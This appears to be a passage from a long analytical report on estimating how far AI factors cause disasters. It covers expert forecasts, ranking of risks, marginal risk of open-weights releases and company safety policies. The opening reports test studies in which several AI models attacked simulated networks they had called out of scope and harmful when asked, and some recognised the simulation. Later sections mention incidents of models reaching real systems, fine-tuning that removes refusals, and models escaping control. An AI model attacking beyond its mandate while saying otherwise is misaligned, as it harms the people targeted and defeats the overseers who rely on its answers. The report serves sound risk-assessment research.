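The same study shows why investigators cannot rely on asking the model what it would have done. With enough information in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still carried out the attack. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would do harm.

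### From test tasks to disasters

Rates from tests like these are much higher than rates in ordinary use. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that researchers find concerning behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Anthropic searched its records for more incidents like those in which its models had gained access to real systems. After a first scan for signs of internet access, it had a model review 9.2 million transcripts, which turned up the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. All four came from cybersecurity exercises that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. Four in 9.2 million is about one in 2 million, compared with 29.2% in AISI's scenarios. The models and events differ, but the gap is so large that the PS of 0.24 clearly does not apply to everyday use.

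FAR could be the same in ordinary use as in the test, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both models' rates were a thousand times lower in ordinary use, FAR would still be 0.78. But there is little reason to expect both rates to fall by the same factor, and OpenAI's results for office tasks suggest otherwise. A model may also behave differently once it recognises a simulation, which Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation of their results. They believe this may have caused some of Astra's attacks. If it raised Astra's rate proportionally more than Sol's, 0.78 is too high. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues left Astra out of their restarted runs because it recognised the simulation too often.

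An attack is also only one step towards a disaster. AISI's simulated network had no security team to notice the intruder, and Help Net Security lists other ways it was easier to attack than a real one, including a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If 1 in 100 attacks by an agent leads to a disaster, whichever model made it, the rates of 29.2% and 6.3% become disaster risks of 0.292% and 0.063%. FAR is still 0.78, but PS falls to about 0.002. If human attackers would also cause the same disaster in 0.5% of cases, the risks become 0.79% and 0.56%, and FAR drops to 0.29.

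The trial of laboratory novices raises a similar difficulty. Success at a typical task became 1.42 times as likely, but the statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted gives only 1.32 for the core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 along a chain of three tasks would have given nearly 2.9. To get from a task to a disaster, somebody also has to estimate how the steps depend on each other, how often defenders would stop an attack and how often the same disaster would come about in another way, and more runs of the test would not supply these numbers.

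## Disasters that have not happened: expert estimates, rankings and time spans

Researchers use expert judgement for the parts of a disaster that no experiment covers. Some break the path to the disaster into steps, collect an estimate for each step and multiply the estimates. Others ask experts directly how likely the disaster is with the factor (p1) and without it (p0). Both methods produce these two risks, so researchers can calculate a probability of necessity (PN) before anything has happened. The PN is then a forecast of how likely the factor is to have been necessary if the disaster happens.

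### Building the two risks from steps

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly risk that a lone attacker or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The factor is a future AI system that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning. It would have to raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial, and help them write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. This factor is still hypothetical, since the 2025 trial of laboratory novices found no increase in its main outcome.

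The model has six parameters: the number of people in each of three groups, the share who could make the virus, the share who would get past the other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The AI system changes only two of them.

| Group | People | Could make the virus, without and with AI | Would try in a given year, without and with AI |
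|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a PhD and laboratory skills | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 per million in both cases |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 per million |

The yearly risk comes to 0.15% without the AI system (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). With the central figures,

FAR = 1 − 0.15/1.05 = 0.86

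PS = (0.0105 − 0.0015)/(1 − 0.0015) = 0.009.

If there is no confounding and the AI system never prevents such an epidemic, PN is also 0.86.

The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the risk without AI comes from the biologists, whom Righetti assumes are the most likely to try, and AI only doubles their rate of success. Righetti guesses that willingness to try doubles in the other two groups, because more people will attempt something once they know it has become easier. Without that doubling, the figures in the table give a fourfold or fivefold increase in risk and a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) a little under 0.8. Righetti also assumes a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, with or without AI. If AI helped health authorities contain outbreaks, p1 and FAR would be lower.

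Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They first estimate the yearly losses from each with little or no use of AI, then ask how an AI system that can solve certain hacking problems would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Because an attack succeeds only if every step does, they ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, to account for how the steps depend on each other.

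Murray and colleagues asked 43 security specialists to take part, and nine agreed. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, even for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play five invented experts. In the ransomware scenario, the humans expected a far larger rise in losses than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. The human and model estimates agreed fairly well on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. One human expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

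In seven of the nine scenarios, AI as it stood in late 2025 raised expected losses. That is not enough to calculate a PN. If AI made every attack twice as costly but no attack more likely, expected losses would double, even though every attack would have happened without AI. Calculating a PN would require defining the disaster by a threshold, such as losses above $10 billion in a year, and estimating the chance of exceeding it with and without AI.

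### Asking for both risks outright

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Dividing the first estimate by the second and subtracting the result from one gives a FAR of 0.8.

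That figure is probably a little too low, because the 0.3% is not quite p0. It is the expert's overall estimate, which already allows for some chance that AI will have the capability. Suppose an expert thought that chance was 10%. Then

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × p0,

so p0 is 0.17% and FAR is 0.89.

A conditional forecast can also mislead in the way the barometer does. Someone who learns that AI matched the virologists by early 2026 will conclude that AI is advancing quickly overall, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason too. Part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% could then reflect other capabilities that tend to arrive at the same time. For PN, forecasters have to estimate the risk if this one capability were missing and everything else had gone as it did.

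The survey comes closer to that in its questions about safeguards. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, and 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. The package included measures against tricking a model into harmful answers and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If the lack of the package is the factor, FAR is 1 − 0.4/1.25 = 0.68.

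### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts estimate the risk of the same disaster over the same period. Expert A says 50% with the factor and 45% without it. Expert B says 2% and 0.2%. If monotonicity holds and there is no confounding, PN is 0.10 according to A and 0.90 according to B. For an inquiry that trusts them equally, the right answer is 0.13, which comes from averaging their risk estimates before calculating PN. Averaging the two PNs instead would give 0.50.

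We get it by averaging the risks first. The average p1 is 26% and the average p0 is 22.6%, so

PN = 1 − 22.6/26 = 0.13.

The reason is that PN applies only once the disaster has happened, and the disaster is itself evidence about which expert was right. A gave it a probability of 50% and B only 2%, so it is 25 times as likely if A is right. By Bayes' rule, equal trust beforehand becomes odds of 25 to 1 in A's favour, or 96% to 4%, and

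PN = 0.96 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.13.

In general, if w is the trust in each expert before the disaster,

PN = (w_A × p1_A × PN_A + w_B × p1_B × PN_B)/(w_A × p1_A + w_B × p1_B).

To reach 0.50, the inquiry would have had to trust B 25 times as much as A before the event.

The combined probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is a simple average, (5% + 1.8%)/2 = 3.4%, because PNS is not conditional on anything. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is weighted slightly the other way, toward B, because it applies to a world with neither the factor nor the disaster, and such a world is evidence for B. The combined PS is 0.034/0.774 = 0.044, which is closer to B's 0.018 than to A's 0.091.

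Years without a disaster therefore affect PN as well. Suppose the factor had been present for five earlier periods of the same length, each equally risky, and no disaster had happened. The chance of this is about 3% if A is right and about 90% if B is right. Trust in A would have fallen from 50% to about 3% before the disaster happened in the sixth period, and PN would be 0.53. An inquiry should start with the trust each expert deserved just before the disaster.

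Murray and colleagues combine their experts' estimates in a way that is consistent with this. In each simulated run, they pick one expert at random, with equal chances, and use only that expert's figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same procedure in general terms. Averaging p1 and p0 over many runs and then dividing would give the right PN. Surveys that report medians are harder to use. The median p1 and the median p0 can come from different people, so their ratio may be one that no expert believes. Medians also don't reflect how far the most alarmed experts are from the rest, which matters because a disaster would shift trust towards those experts.

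### Ranking factors

Several factors are usually present in the same world and contribute to the same disaster. The actual risk, p1, is then the same for all of them, say 10%. Only p0, the risk with a given factor removed, differs, because removing some factors lowers the risk more than removing others.

| Factor removed | Risk without it (p0) | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 4% | 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
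| A misleading safety test | 6% | 0.40 | 0.043 | 0.04 |
| A delayed software update | 9% | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

The three measures always put the factors in the same order here. With p1 fixed, 1 − p0/p1 and p1 − p0 both fall as p0 rises, and so does PS, which equals 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). To rank the factors, experts only need to say which removal would leave the lowest risk. The values in the table assume monotonicity and no confounding for each factor.

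For different disasters, p1 differs too, and the measures can give different rankings. This happens, for example, with a factor that raises the risk of one disaster from 0.01% to 0.1% and a factor that raises the risk of another from 10% to 15%.

| | Rare disaster | Common disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the factor | 0.01% | 10% |
| Risk with the factor | 0.1% | 15% |
| PN | 0.90 | 0.33 |
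| PS | 0.0009 | 0.056 |
| Risk difference | 0.09 points | 5 points |

If both disasters happened, investigators would have much more reason to blame the first factor for its disaster than to blame the second factor for the other. But removing the second factor beforehand would prevent about 56 times as many disasters, so someone who could remove only one should remove the second, unless the rare disaster is more than 56 times as harmful. Ranking factors by PN would direct most prevention effort to rare disasters that have one dominant cause.

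Real estimates show the same pattern in a milder form. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, so the factor is the lack of such efforts.

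| Kind of risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Risk difference | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 points | 0.44 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 0.43 |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 0.39 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 points | 0.58 |

Competition has the lowest risk of the four under business as usual but the highest FAR. Its risk difference is level with that of dangerous capabilities. The confidence intervals are wide (12.0% to 21.6% for competition and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities). Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so different experts may have pictured different policies, and the second column of percentages has no single baseline. The kinds of risk also overlap, since an AI-designed weapon could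 belong to more than one row.

### Ord's existential risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to compare indirect causes of existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. An existential risk factor raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and his main example is war between great powers. According to the passages quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he asks readers to estimate the existential risk over the next hundred years, and then how much of it "would disappear if you knew" that the great powers would not fight each other. He estimates that about a tenth of a total risk of one in six would disappear. In the terms used here, p1 is 16.7%, p0 is 15%, FAR is 0.10 and the risk difference is 1.7 percentage points. Ord concludes that great-power war contributes more to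 existential risk than most of the specific dangers in his book.

The phrase "if you knew" makes the estimate conditional on evidence, whereas PN requires an intervention. News that the great powers will stay at peace for a century would also suggest that they will cooperate on pandemics and AI, so the estimated risk would fall further than if somebody prevented the wars and changed nothing else. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* shows that a purely evidential reading makes the relation symmetric. If Y is a risk factor for a catastrophe X whenever P(X | Y) is greater than P(X), then X is equally a risk factor for Y, because both statements mean only that the two tend to occur together. Comparing p1 with p0 under an intervention removes the symmetry, because preventing wars may prevent a catastrophe, but preventing the catastrophe by other means need not prevent the wars.

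Ord's tenth is also the effect of removing the possibility of war, which differs from the effect of an actual war. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%. If we borrow that figure for Ord's century and the risk is 15% without a war, the risk with a war must be about 19.8% for the overall risk to be 16.7%. FAR for an actual war is then 1 − 15/19.8 = 0.24. So if a catastrophe followed a great-power war, the chance that the war was necessary for it would be more than twice Ord's tenth. An AI inquiry would also have to choose between blaming an event, such as a theft of model weights, and blaming the conditions that made it possible.

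poppinfresh's model puts the chance that a great-power war will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at between 1% and 2%, which is close to Ord's 1.7 points. It leaves out international tension that stops short of war, because the writer was too unsure of its effect. Tension could hinder cooperation and speed up dangerous weapons, but it could also lead countries to try different policies and build better defences. Monotonicity would then fail.

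Ord suggests that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he makes hardly any effort to estimate tractability, although he admits that it is a key parameter. The same objection applies to any ranking by PN or risk difference that removes the factor completely, since nobody can guarantee a century without great-power war. With the figures above, a policy that lowered the chance of such a war from 35% to 30% would reduce existential risk by about 0.24 percentage points, which is the benefit to compare with the policy's cost.

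### Preventing and postponing

The estimates so far cover one year, five years or a century, and the time span affects the result. Suppose a factor raises the yearly risk of some AI disaster from 1% to 2%, and both risks stay constant. As with the 200 years of heat waves, if the yearly risk is p, the probability of at least one disaster in τ years is 1 − (1 − p)^τ.

| Period | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | FAR | PS | Risk difference |
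|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 point |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 18.3% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 8.7 points |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 63.6% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 24.1 points |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 86.7% | 0.27 | 0.64 | 23.3 points |
| 500 years | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.7 points |

The factor doubles the risk in every year, yet over 500 years it seems to make almost no difference, because a disaster in year 30 with the factor and one in year 400 without it both count as "at least one disaster". With these risks, the average wait for the first disaster is 50 years with the factor and 100 years without it. Removing the factor mostly postpones the disaster, which counts as a failure to prevent it if the period is long enough.

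For an inquiry into one disaster, it is more natural to ask how long the disaster would have been delayed without the factor. Suppose the disaster has just happened, and the factor never prevents one. There is a 50% chance that it would have happened this year even without the factor. Otherwise, the risk would have continued at 1% a year. The chance of a delay of at least another 20 years is therefore 0.5 × 0.99^20 = 0.41. For 50 years it is 0.30, and for 100 years 0.18. These figures are more useful than a single PN because readers can decide how long a delay has to be before it counts as prevention. Most people would count even a short delay, just as they blame a person who causes a fatal accident even though the victim would have died eventually.

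"At least one disaster" is also a poor choice of outcome for disasters that can happen repeatedly, such as epidemics or large cyberattacks. For these, a planner should compare expected numbers. Over 100 years, the expected number of disasters is two with the factor and one without it, and removing the factor halves the number over any other period too. The first occurrence is all that matters only if a disaster can happen just once, as with human extinction.

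In that case, lasting prevention requires a yearly risk that keeps falling, not just a lower one. *What is existential security* points out that even a very low yearly risk makes a catastrophe practically certain eventually if it never falls. It quotes Ord's aim of reaching a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Suppose that without the factor, the yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% of its value each year because people use the time to build better defences. The chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 18%. If the risk with the factor stays at 2% forever, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and FAR over all time is 0.82, instead of the 0 it would be if both risks stayed constant. Whether removing a factor prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it therefore depends on what people do with the delay.

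The period matters much less while the total risk is small. With Righetti's yearly risks of 0.15% and 1.05%, FAR is 0.86 over one year, 0.85 over ten and 0.79 over a hundred. These figures assume that the yearly risks stay constant, which is hard to believe of any risk involving AI over a hundred years, or even over ten.

### The charge of false precision

A sceptic can fairly say that a figure like 0.86 makes guesswork look precise, and people who make such estimates give similar warnings. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as writing that his estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief that nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments gave lower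 estimates for catastrophes by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, partly because the tournaments used a much stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million.

The experts' record is not reassuring either. Most of those whom Williams and colleagues surveyed did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This error was about when the factor would be present, so their estimates of p1 and p0 could still be right. Different kinds of expert also disagree systematically. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier forecasting tournament, generalist forecasters mostly gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than specialists did.

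A ratio can be better known than either of the risks in it. In Righetti's model, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, but it multiplies both risks equally, so it cancels out of p0/p1, as some errors in climate models do. Pairing the highest p0 with the lowest p1 would give a negative FAR, and pairing the lowest p0 with the highest p1 would give 0.998. Neither is a suitable bound, because both pairings assume that an expert could be wrong about shared quantities in opposite directions at once. Calculating the ratio separately in each simulated run gives a better range.

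Six subject experts and five generalist forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their estimates appear below with the survey by Williams and colleagues, which covered a different AI capability and a higher death toll.

| Who made the estimate | Yearly risk without the capability | Yearly risk with it | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's author | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.86 |
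| All eleven reviewers (medians) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.83 |
| The six subject experts (medians) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.67 |
| The larger survey's experts (medians) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.80 |

The subject experts' range for the risk without the capability was 0.01% to 1%, a factor of 100. All four values of FAR lie between 0.67 and 0.86. This gives the reply some support, but less than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and Righetti was also one of the researchers on the larger survey. Even when group medians agree, individuals may disagree about the ratio as well.

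Experts agree more closely after seeing the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after respondents saw the results of a mid-2025 laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. Some of that may be conformity, since people who see a group's answers tend to move towards them whether or not the group is right.

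The reply fails if the disagreement is about the factor itself. The human experts and the language model in the ransomware scenario started from the same baseline but differed more than tenfold on how much AI would add to it, so their disagreement does not cancel out. FAR is also stable only when the risk ratio is large, as with the 2021 heat wave. An increase in the ratio from 1.1 to 1.5 raises FAR from 0.09 to 0.33. Expert estimates can therefore support a claim that a factor would probably be necessary for a disaster if most experts think it multiplies the risk several times, but they provide very little support for such a claim if the factor's effect is modest.

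A ranking can be right even when the estimates behind it are badly wrong, as long as those estimates are far apart. The forum writer on great-power war expects more research to change some of the model's probabilities tenfold, but argues that the main conclusions would still hold because the pathways differ so widely in risk. The four kinds of risk in the survey by Saeri and colleagues are too close together for this argument to apply.

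Knowing a ratio well helps planners least, because they need the risk difference. Righetti's central estimate is that the AI system would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, but the 90% range for the total runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year might be well worth the money at the top of that range and hard to justify at the bottom, even though FAR is close to 0.86 at both ends.

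## How far an open-weights release would be the cause

An inquiry into how far an open-weights release caused a disaster has to decide what would have happened without the release. The company might never have built the model. It might have kept the weights private and offered the model only through an interface, which would let the company refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Or it might have published the same weights later. Each alternative is a baseline with its own probability of disaster (p0), so the same release can have several probabilities of necessity (PN) for the same disaster.

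In the hypothetical example below, a company publishes the weights of a model that is somewhat better at hacking than any earlier open model. After the release, a particular large cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening within a year.

| Baseline | What happens without the release | Risk without it (p0) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such model | Nobody has a model of this kind, open or closed | 0.2% | 0.80 |
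| Open models already available | The company never builds the model, and attackers use the weaker open ones | 0.6% | 0.40 |
| Same model behind an interface | Attackers use the weaker open models or try to trick the interface | 0.7% | 0.30 |
| Later release | The model stays behind an interface for six months, then the weights come out | 0.85% | 0.15 |

If the release never prevents an attack and there is no confounding, the last column also gives PN. The four figures are consistent because they are about different decisions. The 0.80 measures the effect of such models existing at all, for which the company is only partly responsible. The 0.30 measures only the effect of deciding to publish the weights. A company that wants to call its release harmless will be tempted to pick a baseline near the bottom of the table, while its critics will be tempted to pick one near the top.

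The same thing happens with real models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at the time but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The release gave attackers something new compared with earlier open models, but nothing new if they could already get the best closed models to help with an attack.

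### Marginal risk

In AI policy, this comparison is called marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An earlier policy brief had recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia.

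Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps that together give p0 and p1. The analyst first names the threat, including the attackers and their resources. The analyst then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, which gives p0. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models raise the risk above that level and considers how easily defenders could respond, which gives p1. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

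Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study may show that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet, so this doesn't show that p1 is higher than p0. In their own preliminary analyses, they found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found it was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person, run it on a phone and easily get round its safeguards.

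Marginal risk in this sense is the risk difference, p1 − p0. For a rare disaster, this difference can be tiny even when the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is high. A company can therefore be right to say before a release that the marginal risk is low, even if a disaster later happens and the release was very probably necessary for it.

The concept has spread quickly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* among the works that use it. The review also cites older, similar ideas, such as a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk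 against the benefits and leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train these models further but could not train similar ones from scratch.

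The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability. In biology, a model rated "High" can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what attackers could get by tricking the public version.

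In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and the model still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small and report that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

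The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not retrain those models in the same way, so they underestimated what attackers could already do, and therefore p0. The comparison with o3 could understate what gpt-oss added. If o3's safeguards keep attackers from getting its full help, the real p0 is lower than the estimate based on o3.

Test scores are also not probabilities of disaster. Converting a lead of 4 points into a FAR requires knowing how fast the risk rises with the score. If the risk doubles every 10 points, a 4-point lead multiplies it by 1.32 and the FAR is 0.24. If it doubles only every 40 points, the FAR is 0.07. Nobody has measured this relationship, so the study supports a ranking of models much better than it supports any particular FAR.

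Few developers provide even this much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. It checked for four evaluation practices. Only one family met all four, and most met none. After a disaster involving one of the others, investigators would have to do the testing themselves, which would be possible because the weights would still be available.

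### Successive releases

Wallace and colleagues qualify their conclusion by warning that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear difference. For example, if the risk of some disaster starts at 1% a year and each of five releases multiplies it by 1.2, the risk rises to about 2.5% a year.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | FAR against the release before | FAR against the start |
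|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Second | 1.44% | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Third | 1.73% | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Fourth | 2.07% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The five releases together have a FAR of 0.60. Each release leaves a share of 1/1.2 = 0.83 unattributed, and these shares multiply, so the series leaves (1/1.2)^5 = 0.40 unattributed. Adding the separate FARs, each about 0.17, would wrongly give a total of 0.83.

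If the disaster happens after the fifth release in a series of open-weights models, an inquiry that looks only at that release will find that it probably wasn't necessary. Removing only the first release might also make almost no difference, because attackers could use its successors. If any one release alone would have been enough for the disaster, the probability of necessity (PN) is 0 for every release. Yet the disaster would probably not have happened without the series. An inquiry should therefore report PN for the whole series as well as for each release.

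By the same arithmetic, a rule allowing any future release that raises the risk by no more than 20% would allow the risk to increase tenfold over 13 releases. A company could also split one large advance into several smaller releases so that each one complies with the rule.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this as a choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In the table, the third column uses a post-AI baseline and the fourth a pre-AI one, if the first release was also the first model of its kind. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

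### Policies that depend on competitors

GovAI's review, published in October 2025, found 13 organisations with a published safety framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. To lower its safeguards, it had to confirm the competitor's lapse rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

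Meta's policy came closest to using a probability of necessity (PN). A model counted as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This amounts to requiring a PN of 1, given that all other available models remain available. If two models can each make the scenario possible, neither meets the definition, even though the danger is at least as great as with one.

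Williams and colleagues at GovAI doubt that companies can apply such policies correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, and a competitor's model is harder to assess than one's own. Even if the assessment is accurate, misuse will stay at the same level only if attackers know that the competitor's model will help them, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two models. Some attackers will use the best-known model, so weakening its safeguards can add risk even if a more dangerous model exists.

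Accidents are a clearer case. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1.99%, assuming they fail independently. So even if an equally dangerous model is already in use, adding a second has a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of about 0.50.

These policies also change what the baseline should be. Suppose company A's release multiplies the risk by 1.2, and companies B and C then cite it to relax their own safeguards, each multiplying the risk by another 1.2. If an inquiry holds the behaviour of B and C fixed, A's FAR is 0.17. But B and C would have kept their safeguards if A had not released its model, so the baseline should exclude all three increases, which makes A's FAR 1 − 1/1.2³ = 0.42. An inquiry into a real disaster could look for evidence of this in the companies' announcements, since OpenAI's policy,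 for example, required it to acknowledge such a change publicly.

### Whether marginal risk is the right measure

Critics of marginal risk say that other dangerous industries do not judge safety this way. GovAI's researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. Small increases in risk can also add up to just as much harm as a large one, because nobody is responsible for the total.

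One argument for using marginal risk is that a decision can change only the difference between p1 and p0. A safeguard that leaves p0 and p1 equal prevents no disasters, however dangerous the world is, and it may cost money and hinder useful research. Williams and colleagues accept this much and call the general approach sensible. They also note that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, because comparing two models can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probability of a catastrophe.

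The defence measures a release's contribution correctly, but it doesn't justify some companies' conclusion that they may therefore release their models. If one release adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, whether that is acceptable depends on how high the risk already is and how many other developers are adding to it. Someone therefore has to limit the total risk, and marginal risk can then help to choose the least burdensome way of staying below that limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* takes a step towards this by recommending that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable.

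*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, combines a relative test with absolute limits. It scales the required testing to how a release compares with the most advanced closed models, so models well below them need only light measures. Used alone, that rule would keep favouring a developer who always stayed the same distance behind, however dangerous models became. But the framework also sets red lines beyond which a developer must suspend a release, and says developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the warning that small increases can compound. Since Z.ai publishes open models itself, outsiders would need to check how strictly it applies the red lines.

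### If someone else would have released it

A developer may reply that someone else would have released a similar model anyway. If so, the release only made the capability available sooner, and the right baseline is a world where a similar model came out later. How much this lowers FAR depends on how much sooner the capability became available and on the period studied.

Suppose a release brings a capability forward by four months and doubles a monthly risk of 0.1%. Without the release, the risk would be 0.1% a month for four months and 0.2% from then on. For a disaster within the four months, FAR is 0.50. Over two years, the risk is 4.69% with the release and 4.31% without it, so

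FAR = 1 − 4.31/4.69 = 0.08.

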